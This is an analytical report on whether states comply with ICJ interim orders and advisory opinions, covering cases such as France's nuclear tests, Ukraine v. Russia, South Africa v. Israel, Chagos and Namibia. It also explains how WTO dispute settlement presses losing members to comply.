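France provides the clearest early example of a great power defying an interim order over a strategic programme. Between 1966 and 1972 it tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over its Polynesian atolls. Australia and New Zealand complained of radioactive fallout, and both sued France at the Court on 9 May 1973. France replied that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction, because France's 1966 acceptance of that jurisdiction excluded disputes connected with national defence, and it stayed away from the proceedings. Australia and New Zealand also relied on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which France no longer considered in force. On 22 June the Court said, by eight votes to six, that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on their territory.

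France began its next series of atmospheric tests a month later. New Zealand sent a frigate to the area with a cabinet minister on board. In January 1974 France withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and that summer it carried out another series.

In June 1974 the office of the new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. The president and his ministers repeated the promise several times. On 20 December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France and that there was nothing left to decide. It never ruled on whether the atmospheric tests were lawful. France kept its promise, but it went on testing underground in Polynesia until 1996. When New Zealand tried to reopen the case in 1995, the Court refused because its 1974 judgment concerned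 only atmospheric tests.

France did not give up a single season of testing because of the order. It stopped atmospheric tests when it had another way to develop its weapons. The lawsuits did increase the diplomatic damage from the tests, and they may have encouraged French leaders to make their promise to stop so publicly. But China also gave up atmospheric tests after 1980, though nobody had sued it. A clear rule that interim orders are binding would not have answered France's main objection, which was that the Court had no right to hear the case.

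### The record after 2001

The most widely cited compliance figure for the period since LaGrand comes from the lawyer Matei Alexianu. According to Beamguard's *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, Alexianu found in 2023 that states had complied about 50 percent of the time, and that the rate was falling. He apparently assessed whether a state had complied in a meaningful way, so partial compliance may have counted.

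Schulte's and Alexianu's figures can be compared, with some care. Saengkrai and Yüksel's data imply that the Court issued interim orders in 13 cases before LaGrand and in 18 between then and the end of 2024. The first 13 include two pairs of twin cases, brought by Australia and New Zealand against France and by Britain and West Germany against Iceland. Counting each pair once gives 11 cases, the same number as Schulte's, so her study appears to cover the whole record before LaGrand. On these figures, the compliance rate rose from 9 percent to about 50 percent.

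If states had complied in eight of the 17 cases up to the end of 2023, a gap this large between the earlier and later compliance rates would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. But this assumes that Schulte and Alexianu used the same standard, and they probably did not. For example, the United States did not resume mining Nicaragua's harbours after the 1984 order, but it kept supporting the Contras. A lenient researcher might call that meaningful compliance. If two of Schulte's ten failures were counted as compliance, the earlier rate would be 27 percent, and a gap as large as the remaining one would arise by chance about one time in four.

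Having one researcher grade both periods in the same way would avoid this problem. Vosloo (2024), in *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ*, provides a dataset designed for this. It covers May 1947 to December 2023 and accompanies a master's thesis at Leiden University on the effect of *LaGrand*.

Setting similar orders side by side also makes the comparison fairer. The middle column below covers all eleven disputes before LaGrand, and the right-hand column gives the main examples since then.

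| What the order concerned | Before LaGrand | After LaGrand |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | The United States executed both men (1998, 1999) | The United States spared three Mexicans while *Avena* was pending (2003) but Texas executed Medellín (2008); Pakistan spared an Indian convicted of spying (2017) |
| Fighting, occupation and mass violence | Burkina Faso and Mali kept a ceasefire (1986); violence or intervention continued in Nicaragua (1984), Bosnia (1993), Bakassi (1996) and Congo (2000) | Thailand and Cambodia complied late and in part (2011); violence continued in Myanmar (2020), Ukraine (2022) and Gaza (2024) |
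| Property, fishing, weapons tests and hostages | Iran (1951, 1979), Iceland (1972) and France (1973) refused | Australia kept seized documents sealed (2014); France left a disputed building in Paris alone (2016) |

States complied more often after LaGrand in cases about executions and property, but there is no sign of improvement in cases about armed conflict. In *Assessing The Effectiveness and Adequacy of Provisional Measures in Genocide Cases*, Karaoğlu compares the Bosnian case, which came before LaGrand, with the later cases against Myanmar, Russia and Israel, and reaches a negative verdict for both periods.

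The overall compliance rate can mislead, as France's behaviour shows. France defied an order in 1973 that would have interrupted its nuclear programme, but obeyed one in 2016 that protected a mansion claimed by Equatorial Guinea. The law was clearer by 2016, but France also had far less to lose by obeying.

The American execution cases are closer to a fair comparison. In 1999 the federal government told the US Supreme Court that the ICJ's order was not binding. By 2008 it could no longer argue this, and it asked Texas to review the cases, but Texas carried out an execution anyway. The LaGrand judgment had removed that legal excuse but gave the federal government no power over a state that would not cooperate. The three Mexicans whom the 2003 order protected survived until the ICJ's judgment, though none of them had an execution date when the ICJ issued the order.

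In other cases, states had more to lose by obeying. In February 2023 the Court ordered Azerbaijan to ensure free movement along the only road linking Armenia with Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region of Azerbaijan. Baghdassarian (2023) reports in *Provisional Measures at the ICJ in the Cases of Armenia and Azerbaijan* that the blockade of the road was unchanged after 43 days. Azerbaijan took the region by force that September, and almost all of its Armenian inhabitants fled.

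### How LaGrand changed the orders themselves

Even a perfectly consistent count would not isolate the effect of binding force, because states and judges also reacted to the judgment. Once an interim order was clearly binding, it was more useful to the state that requested it, and the Court had more reason to be careful about granting it. To test both ideas, Saengkrai and Yüksel split every request up to the end of 2024 into its separate items, 252 in all, and recorded what the Court did with each.

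The share of cases in which states requested interim orders rose from 33 percent before LaGrand to 42 percent afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of items requested per case roughly doubled, from 2.8 to 5.9. The Court also became more likely to order at least one measure, doing so in 67 percent of the cases with a request, up from 39 percent.

The Court became more selective about what it granted after declaring its interim orders binding. The number of measures it ordered that nobody had requested fell from 23 to 10. In cases that involved neither armed hostilities nor a threat to human life, the chance of the Court rejecting a requested item rose by about 30 percentage points, and the chance of it granting one in full fell by about 15. In cases about armed hostilities, it granted more items in part, often by narrowing them or by placing the same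 duty on both sides. Since 2009 it has also required the applicant to show that the rights it claims are at least plausible, and in most recent cases it has wanted some evidence that the other state is violating them.

These changes affect the compliance rate in opposite directions. Narrower and better-founded orders should be easier to obey. But a state given six instructions has more ways to fall short than a state given two, and a court that turns down more requests in ordinary disputes will issue a larger share of its orders in wars. Some applicants also sue mainly to get an interim order they can use as political pressure, even if they expect the other side to ignore it. Saengkrai and Yüksel present their findings as correlations and point out that states may simply have hired better lawyers and learned from earlier cases. Nobody can say how much of the rise in compliance, or of its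 recent decline, would remain without these effects.

### Ukraine v. Russia

When Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention in February 2022, it asked the Court for four measures, according to Gapsa, a legal scholar who analysed the order and Russia's response. Ukraine asked that Russia suspend its military operations, that armed groups directed or supported by Russia do the same, that Russia refrain from aggravating the dispute, and that it report to the Court on its compliance.

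On 16 March, the Court ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend the operations and to ensure that forces it directed or supported took no steps to further them. It unanimously ordered both sides not to aggravate the dispute. It did not require Russia to report on its compliance, perhaps because it expected defiance, as Gapsa suggests.

Russia had not attended the hearing. In a letter, it argued that the Court had no jurisdiction because the dispute was about self-defence under the UN Charter, not the Genocide Convention. Webb reports that the Kremlin's spokesman rejected the order at once, saying that the Court needed both parties' consent. Russia's ambassador to the UN later complained of political pressure on the judges and listed Western breaches of international law, including NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and the American refusal to carry out the *Nicaragua* judgment. Gapsa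 points out that one state's breach does not excuse another's.

Russia withdrew from around Kyiv within weeks of the order, but only after its attack on the city had failed, and it kept fighting elsewhere. It therefore complied with neither of the two main measures.

For almost two years, Russia ignored the Court's order to suspend military operations on the ground that the Court lacked jurisdiction. In February 2024 the Court accepted much of this argument. It ruled that the Genocide Convention did not allow it to decide whether the invasion was lawful, and kept only Ukraine's request for a declaration that Ukraine had not committed genocide. The ruling did not affect whether the invasion was lawful under the UN Charter, and the Court did not say whether Russia had breached the order in the meantime. Völkerrechtsblog's *When does the obligation to comply with provisional measures end* argues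 that the order to suspend military operations probably lapsed with this decision, while the order not to aggravate the dispute probably remains in force.

Ukraine did better in an earlier case against Russia. In April 2017 the Court ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. Russia kept its ban on the Mejlis. In January 2024 the Court found that Ukraine had not proved that the ban was racial discrimination, but that Russia had still breached the 2017 order by maintaining it. The Court also found that the invasion had breached the order not to aggravate the dispute.

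That ruling had little effect on Russia, because the Court only declared that a breach had occurred. The Court was no stricter with Nicaragua, which broke an interim order in a border dispute with Costa Rica and made a second round of hearings necessary. In 2015 the Court even refused to make Nicaragua pay for those hearings, though four judges would have done so.

### South Africa v. Israel

South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention in December 2023, during the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October. Unlike Russia, Israel argued its case at the hearings. The Court has issued three sets of measures but has not yet decided whether Israel committed genocide.

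The first order, of 26 January 2024, required Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts, to ensure its army committed none, to prevent and punish public incitement to genocide, to enable aid and basic services, to preserve evidence, and to report within a month. It did not grant South Africa's request that Israel be told to suspend its military operations. Alexianu notes that no more than two of the seventeen judges opposed any of the measures ordered. Aharon Barak, the judge Israel had chosen for the case, voted for those on incitement and aid.

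Israel rejected the accusation of genocide as baseless. It said that it was defending itself, already obeying the laws of war and allowing aid in. Compliance with the first two measures is very hard to grade because they mostly repeat what the Genocide Convention already requires. Whether a researcher finds a grave breach or none therefore depends on whether they believe that Israel committed genocide. The measure on aid is easier to check. Deliveries fell in February, and Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other organisations concluded within a month that Israel was not complying.

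On 28 March the Court unanimously ordered Israel to ensure large-scale aid, in full cooperation with the United Nations, and to open more land crossings. Israel opened more routes in April, and deliveries rose for a time. This was partial compliance, but the order may not have caused it. On 1 April Israeli strikes had killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, and President Biden then told Prime Minister Netanyahu that American policy would depend on immediate steps to protect civilians and aid workers.

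The third order followed on 24 May, after Israel had moved into Rafah, the last large refuge for displaced people. By thirteen votes to two, the Court told Israel to halt its offensive there, keep the Rafah crossing open for aid, and let UN investigators into Gaza. The first instruction was ambiguous because it referred to an offensive and other actions "which may inflict" living conditions that could destroy the Palestinians as a group. Some judges thought Israel had to stop the whole Rafah offensive, and others thought it had to stop only operations with that effect. Israel adopted the narrower reading, said it was conducting no such operations, and continued the offensive. The other two instructions were clearer, but the crossing stayed closed to aid and Israel did not admit the UN's commission of inquiry.

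In March 2025 Israel stopped all aid to Gaza for eleven weeks. It said that enough food had entered during a recent ceasefire and that Hamas was stealing supplies. Two orders requiring aid were in force, so the stoppage was almost certainly a breach. A ceasefire brokered by the United States ended the full-scale war that October.

Israel's record is therefore mixed. It took part in the case, filed its reports and at times let in more aid, but it did not let the orders determine how it fought. Israel may have done more than Russia partly because it depends on allies who care about the Court. Yet those allies mostly pressed Israel over particular events rather than the orders, and the United States had already held back a shipment of heavy bombs because of concerns about Rafah before the Court issued its third order.

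### Reports to the Court and the new Article 78

The Court has tried to improve compliance by monitoring it more closely. Since 2020 it has been able to appoint a committee of three judges to examine what the parties say about carrying out an interim order and to recommend further steps. The Court also often requires the losing state to report on what it has done. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026), states have always filed the required reports but have disobeyed the substance of the orders in about half of the cases since 2001.

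States always carry out the duty to report but obey the duty to stop an attack much less often. Both duties can appear in the same order and are equally binding, so something else must explain the difference, most obviously how much a state gives up by obeying.

Until recently, states' reports on their compliance with interim orders were almost always confidential. Article 78 of the Rules of Court said only that the judges could request information about how an interim order was being implemented. The amended version, in force since 2 February 2026, expressly lets the Court require a report by a set date. The Court must then publish all or part of the report as soon as possible after hearing the parties' views, unless a party objects and the judges decide to keep it confidential.

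The Court applied the idea before the new rule took effect. On 12 January 2026, with no objection from either side, it published the twelve reports Myanmar had filed since 2020, almost 1,600 pages in all, along with The Gambia's comments.

Publishing compliance reports should make it harder for a government to tell the judges one thing and the public another, and it gives journalists and investigators claims to check. But a government that knows the public will read its report may write it as propaganda or refuse to file it, and the new rule does not guarantee the other side a published reply. Much will depend on what the judges do when a state objects to publication. Under a similar rule for written pleadings, the Court has never published a document over a party's express objection, according to Völkerrechtsblog. If it treats compliance reports the same way, the states with the most to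 hide will be able to keep theirs secret by objecting.

### Can an order matter if the state ignores it?

Alexianu argues that compliance is the wrong measure of success, or at least an incomplete one. In his view, an interim order also helps other governments and institutions put pressure on the state, shows both sides how the judges see the case so far, and publicly affirms rules such as the ban on genocide. Schulte had similarly concluded that most of the older orders were of some use to the state that obtained them.

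There is good evidence that governments use the orders. After the 2022 order against Russia, the General Assembly passed two resolutions that referred to it, both by large majorities. Alexianu expected the first order on Gaza to help human rights groups in the Netherlands suing to stop exports of fighter-jet parts to Israel. A Dutch appeal court ordered a halt in February 2024, though it relied mainly on arms-export rules and the laws of war. The Palestinian rights group Al-Haq has examined what the Gaza orders mean for other states and for companies.

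It is harder to show that this pressure changed the losing state's behavior. Alexianu acknowledges that it did not stop Russia. He thought Israel would be more responsive, but the best example of Israel responding is the increase in aid in April 2024, which American anger over the deaths of aid workers explains at least as well.

States were also using interim orders in these ways long before 2001. Britain obtained one against Iran in 1951, when Iran was nationalising its oil industry, and the oil company then cited it in national courts to support its claim to the oil. Ramsden and Jiang (2022), in *The Dialogic Function of ICJ Provisional Measures Decisions*, describe how the Security Council cited the 1979 order when it deplored Iran's continued detention of the American hostages and threatened further measures. The Soviet Union then vetoed the sanctions. Eight days after obtaining its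 order of April 1993, Bosnia asked the Council to protect the town of Srebrenica, and the Council adopted a new resolution the same day. Two years later Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys there.

Declaring the orders binding may have given such appeals more weight, since a government that ignores an order can no longer say it merely declined advice. But most of the benefits Alexianu describes come from a respected court stating its view in public, which it can do without issuing binding orders.

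## Do states act on advisory opinions that do not bind them?

States with a lot at stake have usually rejected advisory opinions that went against them, often arguing that the opinions are not binding. Israel kept building its barrier in the West Bank after the ICJ found it illegal in 2004, and Britain still governs the Chagos Islands nearly eight years after the Court found that it had to leave "as rapidly as possible". But Britain signed a treaty in 2025 to give up the islands, and the British government says the opinion was part of the reason.

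### How a non-binding opinion takes effect

A state that ignores an advisory opinion may still be breaching the law the Court described in it. Sthoeger's *How Do States React to Advisory Opinions?* quotes Judge André Gros, who argued in 1972 that the Court's reasoning has the same weight in an opinion as in a judgment, because "there are no two ways of declaring the law". A government can reject the Court's reading, but it then has to convince others that the judges got the law wrong.

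After a court gives an advisory opinion, the body that requested it usually acts next. The General Assembly can turn the findings into demands, set a deadline and ask UN agencies to change their practice. Other courts can adopt the findings in binding rulings. Campaigners can cite an opinion against their own government, though national judges do not always accept the argument. When Chagos islanders relied on the 2019 opinion in the English Court of Appeal, the judges replied that it was not a binding decision in a dispute between parties.

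Governments take advisory proceedings seriously. Garay and colleagues count 117 states that made written submissions in at least one of three recent cases, on Chagos, the occupied Palestinian territory and climate change. Some states have also done what an opinion implied when it required little of them. After a Jewish militant group murdered the UN mediator Count Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem in 1948, the Court advised that the UN could claim compensation for harm to its staff, and Israel paid.

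A few treaties make certain opinions binding. Besides the constitution of the International Labour Organization, the main example is the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. If the UN and a member state disagree about the convention, the UN can request an opinion, which both must accept as "decisive". The UN used this procedure after Malaysian courts allowed defamation suits against one of its human rights experts, Param Cumaraswamy. In 1999 the Court found that he was immune, and a court in Kuala Lumpur gave effect to the opinion the following year.

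### The wall in the West Bank

In 2002 Israel began building a barrier, mostly fence but concrete wall in some built-up areas, which it said would keep out suicide bombers. Most of the route ran inside the West Bank. In December 2003 the General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion on it. Israel objected to the proceedings in writing and did not argue the facts. On 9 July 2004 the Court found, by fourteen votes to one, that building the barrier on occupied territory was illegal. It said Israel had to stop, take down the parts it had built there and make good the damage.

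Eleven days later the Assembly demanded that Israel comply, by 150 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions. Every member of the European Union voted in favour, and the United States and Australia voted against. The Assembly also asked for a register of the damage and created it in 2006. The register's office in Vienna has collected more than 70,000 claims from Palestinians, but it has no power to pay them, and Israel does not cooperate with it. The records would be useful if Israel ever agreed to pay compensation.

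The Israeli Supreme Court had begun to rule on the barrier's route before the ICJ gave its opinion. On 30 June 2004, in a case brought by the village of Beit Sourik, it held that the army could build a barrier in occupied territory for security, but not where the harm to residents was out of proportion to the benefit. It struck down about 30 kilometres of the route near Jerusalem.

In *Mara'abe* (2005) the Israeli judges had to respond to the ICJ directly. Sthoeger reports that they called it the "highest judicial body in international law" and said its interpretation deserved full weight. But they declined to treat the whole barrier as illegal. They thought the two courts had reached different results mainly because the ICJ knew too little about Israel's security needs, which was partly Israel's own doing. They continued to examine the barrier segment by segment, and told the government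 to reconsider a loop around the settlement of Alfei Menashe that cut off several Palestinian villages. In 2007 they ordered a change at the village of Bil'in, and the army moved the fence there four years later.

Israel had finished about 190 kilometres of the barrier by early 2004. By the early 2020s it had built roughly 65 percent of a planned route of just over 700 kilometres, and about 85 percent of that route lay inside the West Bank. A revision in February 2005 did make the route less intrusive, reducing the share of the West Bank that would fall on the Israeli side from about 17 percent in the version the ICJ considered to about 10 percent.

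The *Beit Sourik* ruling explains most of that change, since it bound the army and came first. The ICJ may have added some pressure. In August 2004 a team under Israel's attorney general warned that the ICJ's opinion could expose the country to sanctions, and advised the government to take it into account. Palestinian villagers therefore recovered some land through an Israeli court. Israel has not complied with the ICJ's main finding, that no part of the barrier could stand on occupied territory.

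### The occupation and the UN agencies

In 2022 the Assembly asked the Court a much broader question, about the legality of the occupation itself. On 19 July 2024 the judges found, by eleven votes to four, that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and that Israel had to end it as rapidly as possible. They also found, by fourteen to one, that Israel had to stop all new settlement activity and remove the settlers. On 18 September 2024 the Assembly voted 124 to 14, with 43 abstentions, to demand that Israel leave within twelve months.

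Israel rejected the opinion, and the deadline passed without a withdrawal. During those twelve months, the Israeli government announced 22 new settlements and approved E1, a large housing project east of Jerusalem that would separate the northern West Bank from the south.

Some other governments acted on the opinion. The Court had found that all states must not help Israel maintain its presence in the occupied Palestinian territory. In October 2024 the Irish government dropped its long-standing legal objection to banning trade with the settlements, saying that the opinion had changed the context. Slovenia and Spain banned imports from the settlements in 2025. This trade is small, so the bans put little economic pressure on Israel.

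The 2025 opinion concerned Israel's treatment of UN agencies, above all UNRWA, which provides schools, clinics and aid for Palestinian refugees. Israel's parliament had passed laws against the agency in October 2024. *Israel demolishes structures inside UNRWA compound* (Oelofse, 2026) reports that Israel justified the ban by claiming that militants had infiltrated UNRWA, which the UN strongly denies. On 22 October 2025 the Court found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that a significant part of the agency's staff belonged to Hamas.

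The UN General Assembly's *80/116. Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) lists the duties the Court identified. Israel must ensure that the population has food, water and medical care, and must allow relief, including from UNRWA, as long as supplies are inadequate. It must also respect the immunity of UN staff and premises. The Assembly added that Israel cannot revoke UN immunities on its own and must raise any complaint about their abuse through existing procedures. The duties on aid overlap with those in the binding interim orders in *South Africa v. Israel*.

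The resolution passed on 12 December 2025 by 139 votes to 12, with 19 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and its UN mission's *Explanation of Position Before the Vote on a UN General Assembly Resolution* (2025) called the idea that the Assembly could compel a country to work with any organisation a "gross infringement on sovereignty".

Israel's parliament then strengthened the laws against UNRWA that same month, and on 14 January 2026 Israeli forces entered one of the agency's health centres in East Jerusalem and ordered it to close, as UN Geneva (2026) reports. Six days later Israeli crews began demolishing UNRWA's headquarters in the Sheikh Jarrah district. The UN Secretary-General had reminded Prime Minister Netanyahu less than two weeks earlier that the compound was inviolable, according to the United Nations' *Condemning in ‘Strongest Terms’ Demolition of UN Palestine Refugee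 Agency Sheikh Jarrah*. In August Israel moved to seize the agency's Kalandia vocational training centre and began dismantling it (Arab News, *UN chief blasts ‘unlawful’ Israeli entry into UNRWA’s Kalandia center*, 2026).

Middle East Eye reports that the Secretary-General, in a letter of 8 January 2026 to the Assembly's president, hinted at taking Israel to the ICJ under the 1946 convention. The UN cannot bring a contentious case, so it would have to request another opinion under the convention's procedure. The judges would probably repeat much of what they found in October 2025, but this time Israel would have a treaty duty to accept the opinion. In Israel, ten Palestinian residents and two human rights groups have challenged the laws in the High Court, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to hear challenge to laws restricting UNRWA operations*.

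### Chagos: from rejection to treaty

The Chagos Archipelago is a group of more than 60 small islands in the Indian Ocean that Britain governed as part of its colony of Mauritius. In 1965 Mauritian representatives at a conference in London agreed to separate the islands from Mauritius in exchange for £3 million, according to Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026). Britain then made the largest island, Diego Garcia, available for a joint military base with the United States and removed the inhabitants, as many as 2,000 people. Mauritius became independent in 1968 without the islands.

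Mauritius could not sue Britain over the Chagos Islands at the ICJ, because Britain's general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with other Commonwealth countries. Instead, it persuaded the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, by 94 votes to 15 with 65 abstentions. Critics saw this as a way around the need for British consent. The Court decided to answer because the question concerned decolonisation, in which the Assembly has a long-standing role.

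On 25 February 2019 the Court found, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. The colony's representatives had not been free to refuse the separation of the Chagos Islands while Britain still ruled them. Britain therefore had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. In May the Assembly gave it six months to withdraw, by 116 votes to 6 with 56 abstentions. The resolution demanded far more than the request for an opinion had, yet fewer states opposed it, because the opinion had made it harder to side with Britain.

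Britain replied that the opinion was not binding and that the base depended on British sovereignty. It repeated its promise to hand over the islands once it no longer needed them for defence, a promise that an Annex VII tribunal had declared binding in 2015. The Assembly's deadline expired in November 2019.

#### From opinion to judgment

Mauritius then asked ITLOS to draw its sea boundary with the Maldives, measured from the Chagos Islands. The Maldives objected that the judges would first have to decide whether Britain or Mauritius owned the islands, and that Britain was not a party to the case. Under a long-standing rule, an international court will not decide a case if it must first rule on the rights of an absent state.

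On 28 January 2021 a special chamber of ITLOS rejected the objection. It held that the ICJ's findings, though not binding, were "authoritative" and had legal effect. It also held that Mauritius could count as the coastal state even before Britain had left. Some scholars criticised the chamber for treating an advisory opinion much like a judgment that had settled who owned the islands. The chamber drew the boundary in April 2023, in a ruling that binds Mauritius and the Maldives but not Britain.

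UN agencies also began to change their practice. In August 2021 the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, stopped recognising stamps from the "British Indian Ocean Territory", Britain's name for the islands. In 2022, lawyers at the UN's food agency advised that a tuna-fishing commission should treat the islands as part of Mauritius.

#### The 2025 treaty and its collapse

After trying throughout 2021 and 2022 to dissuade Mauritius from further legal action, Britain opened negotiations on sovereignty in November 2022. The Conservative government held eleven rounds of talks, and its Labour successor signed a treaty on 22 May 2025 that recognises Mauritius as sovereign over all the islands. Britain would keep the powers it needs to run the base on Diego Garcia for 99 years and would pay at least £120 million a year, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal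 by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026). Mauritius could resettle the former islanders and their descendants anywhere except on Diego Garcia.

The treaty has not entered into force, because Britain first has to update its 1966 agreement with the United States about the base. The US government had welcomed the treaty, but in January 2026 President Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". On 13 April a minister told Parliament that British and American officials had agreed the new text but that its political approval had stalled, according to Hansard's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026). The minister said the bill to implement the treaty therefore could not pass before the session ended, and it lapsed.

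The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the American reversal to quarrels with Britain over Greenland and the use of the base for attacks on Iran. Neither quarrel concerned whether Britain owned the islands.

In September the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, confirmed that the treaty could not go ahead without American support. In early November Prime Minister Andy Burnham and his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to draw up a joint plan by the end of December, according to allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026). Burnham has spoken of a "recast" of the deal (Le Mauricien's *Andy Burnham parle de Recast de l’accord sur Diego* (2026)). Britain still administers the islands.

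#### What moved Britain?

In its *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025), Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office told Parliament that the opinion and the Assembly's resolution were not binding but had had "meaningful real-world impact", citing the ITLOS ruling and the decision on stamps. The government's greatest fear was that Mauritius would find a way to obtain a binding judgment, which could have disrupted the base's communications and flight clearances and made contractors harder to find.

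A government that needed votes for an unpopular treaty had reason to exaggerate the legal danger. But the Conservatives, who now call the treaty a surrender and deny that Britain had to sign it, opened the negotiations while in office. This supports the government's claim that officials in both parties took the threat seriously. Sthoeger, who has worked for Britain on the dispute, also links the decision to negotiate to the opinion and the events that followed it.

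The order of events supports the same conclusion. Britain and Mauritius had discussed sovereignty as early as January 2009, as one MP reminded the Commons, but Britain did not give it up. It resisted for more than three years after the opinion, and changed course only after ITLOS and the UN agencies had used it. Other pressures may have contributed. In 2022 Britain was asking African and Asian governments to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and disregarding a finding about colonial rule weakened its case.

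The base explains the form of the agreement better than the opinion does. Britain would give up its title to the islands only if it kept the use of Diego Garcia, and Mauritius had already promised that the base could stay. If Mauritius had insisted on closing it, there would almost certainly have been no treaty. The opinion probably helped persuade Britain to negotiate about sovereignty, which four decades of Mauritian diplomacy had failed to do. But it gave Mauritius no influence over the United States, whose consent Britain needed.

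### Namibia: nineteen years to independence

South Africa had governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, since the First World War under a mandate from the League of Nations. Ethiopia and Liberia brought a contentious case against it, but in 1966, after almost six years, the ICJ dismissed their claims without deciding whether South Africa had broken its duties. The General Assembly ended the mandate a few months later, but South Africa continued to govern the territory.

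In 1970 the Security Council asked the Court for an advisory opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia. On 21 June 1971 the Court found, by thirteen votes to two, that the presence was illegal and that South Africa had to withdraw immediately. It also found that other states had to avoid any dealings that implied South Africa's rule was lawful. The Council endorsed these conclusions, but Britain, sometimes joined by France and the United States, kept vetoing draft resolutions on Namibia.

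Namibia became independent in March 1990. In December 1988, South Africa had agreed to leave under a deal that also provided for Cuban troops to leave neighbouring Angola. By then South Africa had fought a long and expensive war, faced growing sanctions over apartheid, and could see that the Cold War was ending. These pressures explain the timing much better than the 1971 advisory opinion does. The opinion probably mattered more in the years before the deal. South Africa tried to set up a dependent local government in Namibia, but no other country recognised it. This lack of recognition preserved the UN's plan for free elections, which became the basis of the final settlement.

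### The climate opinion and the missing count

It is too early to tell whether states will act on the Court's climate change opinion, delivered unanimously in July 2025. The judges found that states have legal duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and that a state that breaches them may have to make reparation. On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly welcomed the opinion and called on all states to meet these duties, and litigants have begun to use it in national courts, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice is Influencing Domestic Jurisprudence*. Völkerrechtsblog's *In Between the Lines* (2026) notes its influence on legal debates about the right to life and state responsibility. Any effect on emissions would take years to appear, and would be hard to separate from the effects of changing energy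 prices and technology.

Nobody appears to have graded states' responses to all of the ICJ's advisory opinions by a common standard. The main compliance studies, including Jones's, leave them out. Mitchell and Hensel searched the interwar court's advisory opinions, but only for rulings on territory, rivers and sea areas. ASIL's *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* coded what states argued before the judges in the climate case, not what they did afterwards.

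The Court has given only about 30 opinions, so one researcher could grade the responses to all of them. Deciding what counts as a response would be harder. Many opinions concern the UN's own powers and require nothing of any particular state. The opinions on the wall and on Chagos were each clearly directed at one state, but they also set out duties for every other state, and the climate opinion concerns nearly two hundred governments. A fair study would have to grade those other states separately. For the opinion on the occupied territory, for example, it would record Israel's refusal to withdraw alongside the import bans in Slovenia and Spain.

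## How does the WTO press losing states to comply, and how often does it work?

A state that loses at the WTO gets a deadline to comply, faces a second panel if the winner thinks it has not complied, and may eventually face trade sanctions. The ICJ has no comparable process. In cases up to 2015, losing members changed the offending measure by the deadline in just under half of cases, and on time or late in at least 70 percent. Since December 2019, a member that loses before a panel has usually been able to keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeal.

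### From the ruling to sanctions

The pressure starts when the Dispute Settlement Body adopts the report. The losing member then has 30 days to say how it will respond. If it cannot comply at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time". The two sides usually agree on the length, but if they cannot, an arbitrator sets it, and the WTO's rules suggest a maximum of 15 months. *Legalization and Compliance* (Kucik, Peritz and Puig, 2022) found that losing members had 335 days on average.

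The loser also has to report regularly on its progress until the dispute is resolved. This puts little pressure on a government that is willing to keep filing reports. *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026) shows that the United States was by then on the 243rd addendum to its report in a copyright case it had lost in 2000.

When the deadline arrives, the losing state often says it has complied and the winner disagrees. A compliance panel, made up of the original panellists if possible, then decides whether the new measure is lawful. The panel is supposed to rule within 90 days but usually takes longer, and either side can appeal its ruling.

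If the breach continues and the winner asks to retaliate, the loser can ask arbitrators, again the original panellists if they are available, to review the proposed amount. The arbitrators also check the winner's choice of targets. The winner should first suspend trade benefits in the sector where the breach occurred, and may turn to other sectors or agreements only if retaliating there would be impracticable or ineffective.

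The rules do not make clear whether the winner must wait for the compliance panel before asking to retaliate. Permission is automatic only until 30 days after the reasonable period ends, long before a compliance panel can finish, so governments often sign an agreement on the order of the steps. In early 2026, Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate against the European Union in a dispute over palm oil. The EU objected and then amended its rules on biofuels, according to the EU's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026). Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that by June the two sides had agreed on a sequence of steps, although Indonesia still denied that the EU had complied.

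### How arbitrators set the amount

Suppose Norland imposes an illegal duty on steel at the start of 2020, and Sudmark's steel exports to Norland fall from $300 million to $180 million a year. Sudmark wins its case, and Norland's deadline to comply is mid-2023. Norland makes a cosmetic change, which a compliance panel rejects a year later. Sudmark asks to retaliate for $200 million a year, a figure that includes sales its iron mines lost because its steelworks needed less ore.

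The arbitrators compare Norland's actual imports, $180 million a year, with the $300 million it would have imported if it had complied by the deadline. The difference is $120 million a year. They leave out the mines because the illegal duty did not apply to ore. From January 2025, Sudmark may impose prohibitive duties on $120 million worth of Norland's goods each year until Norland complies.

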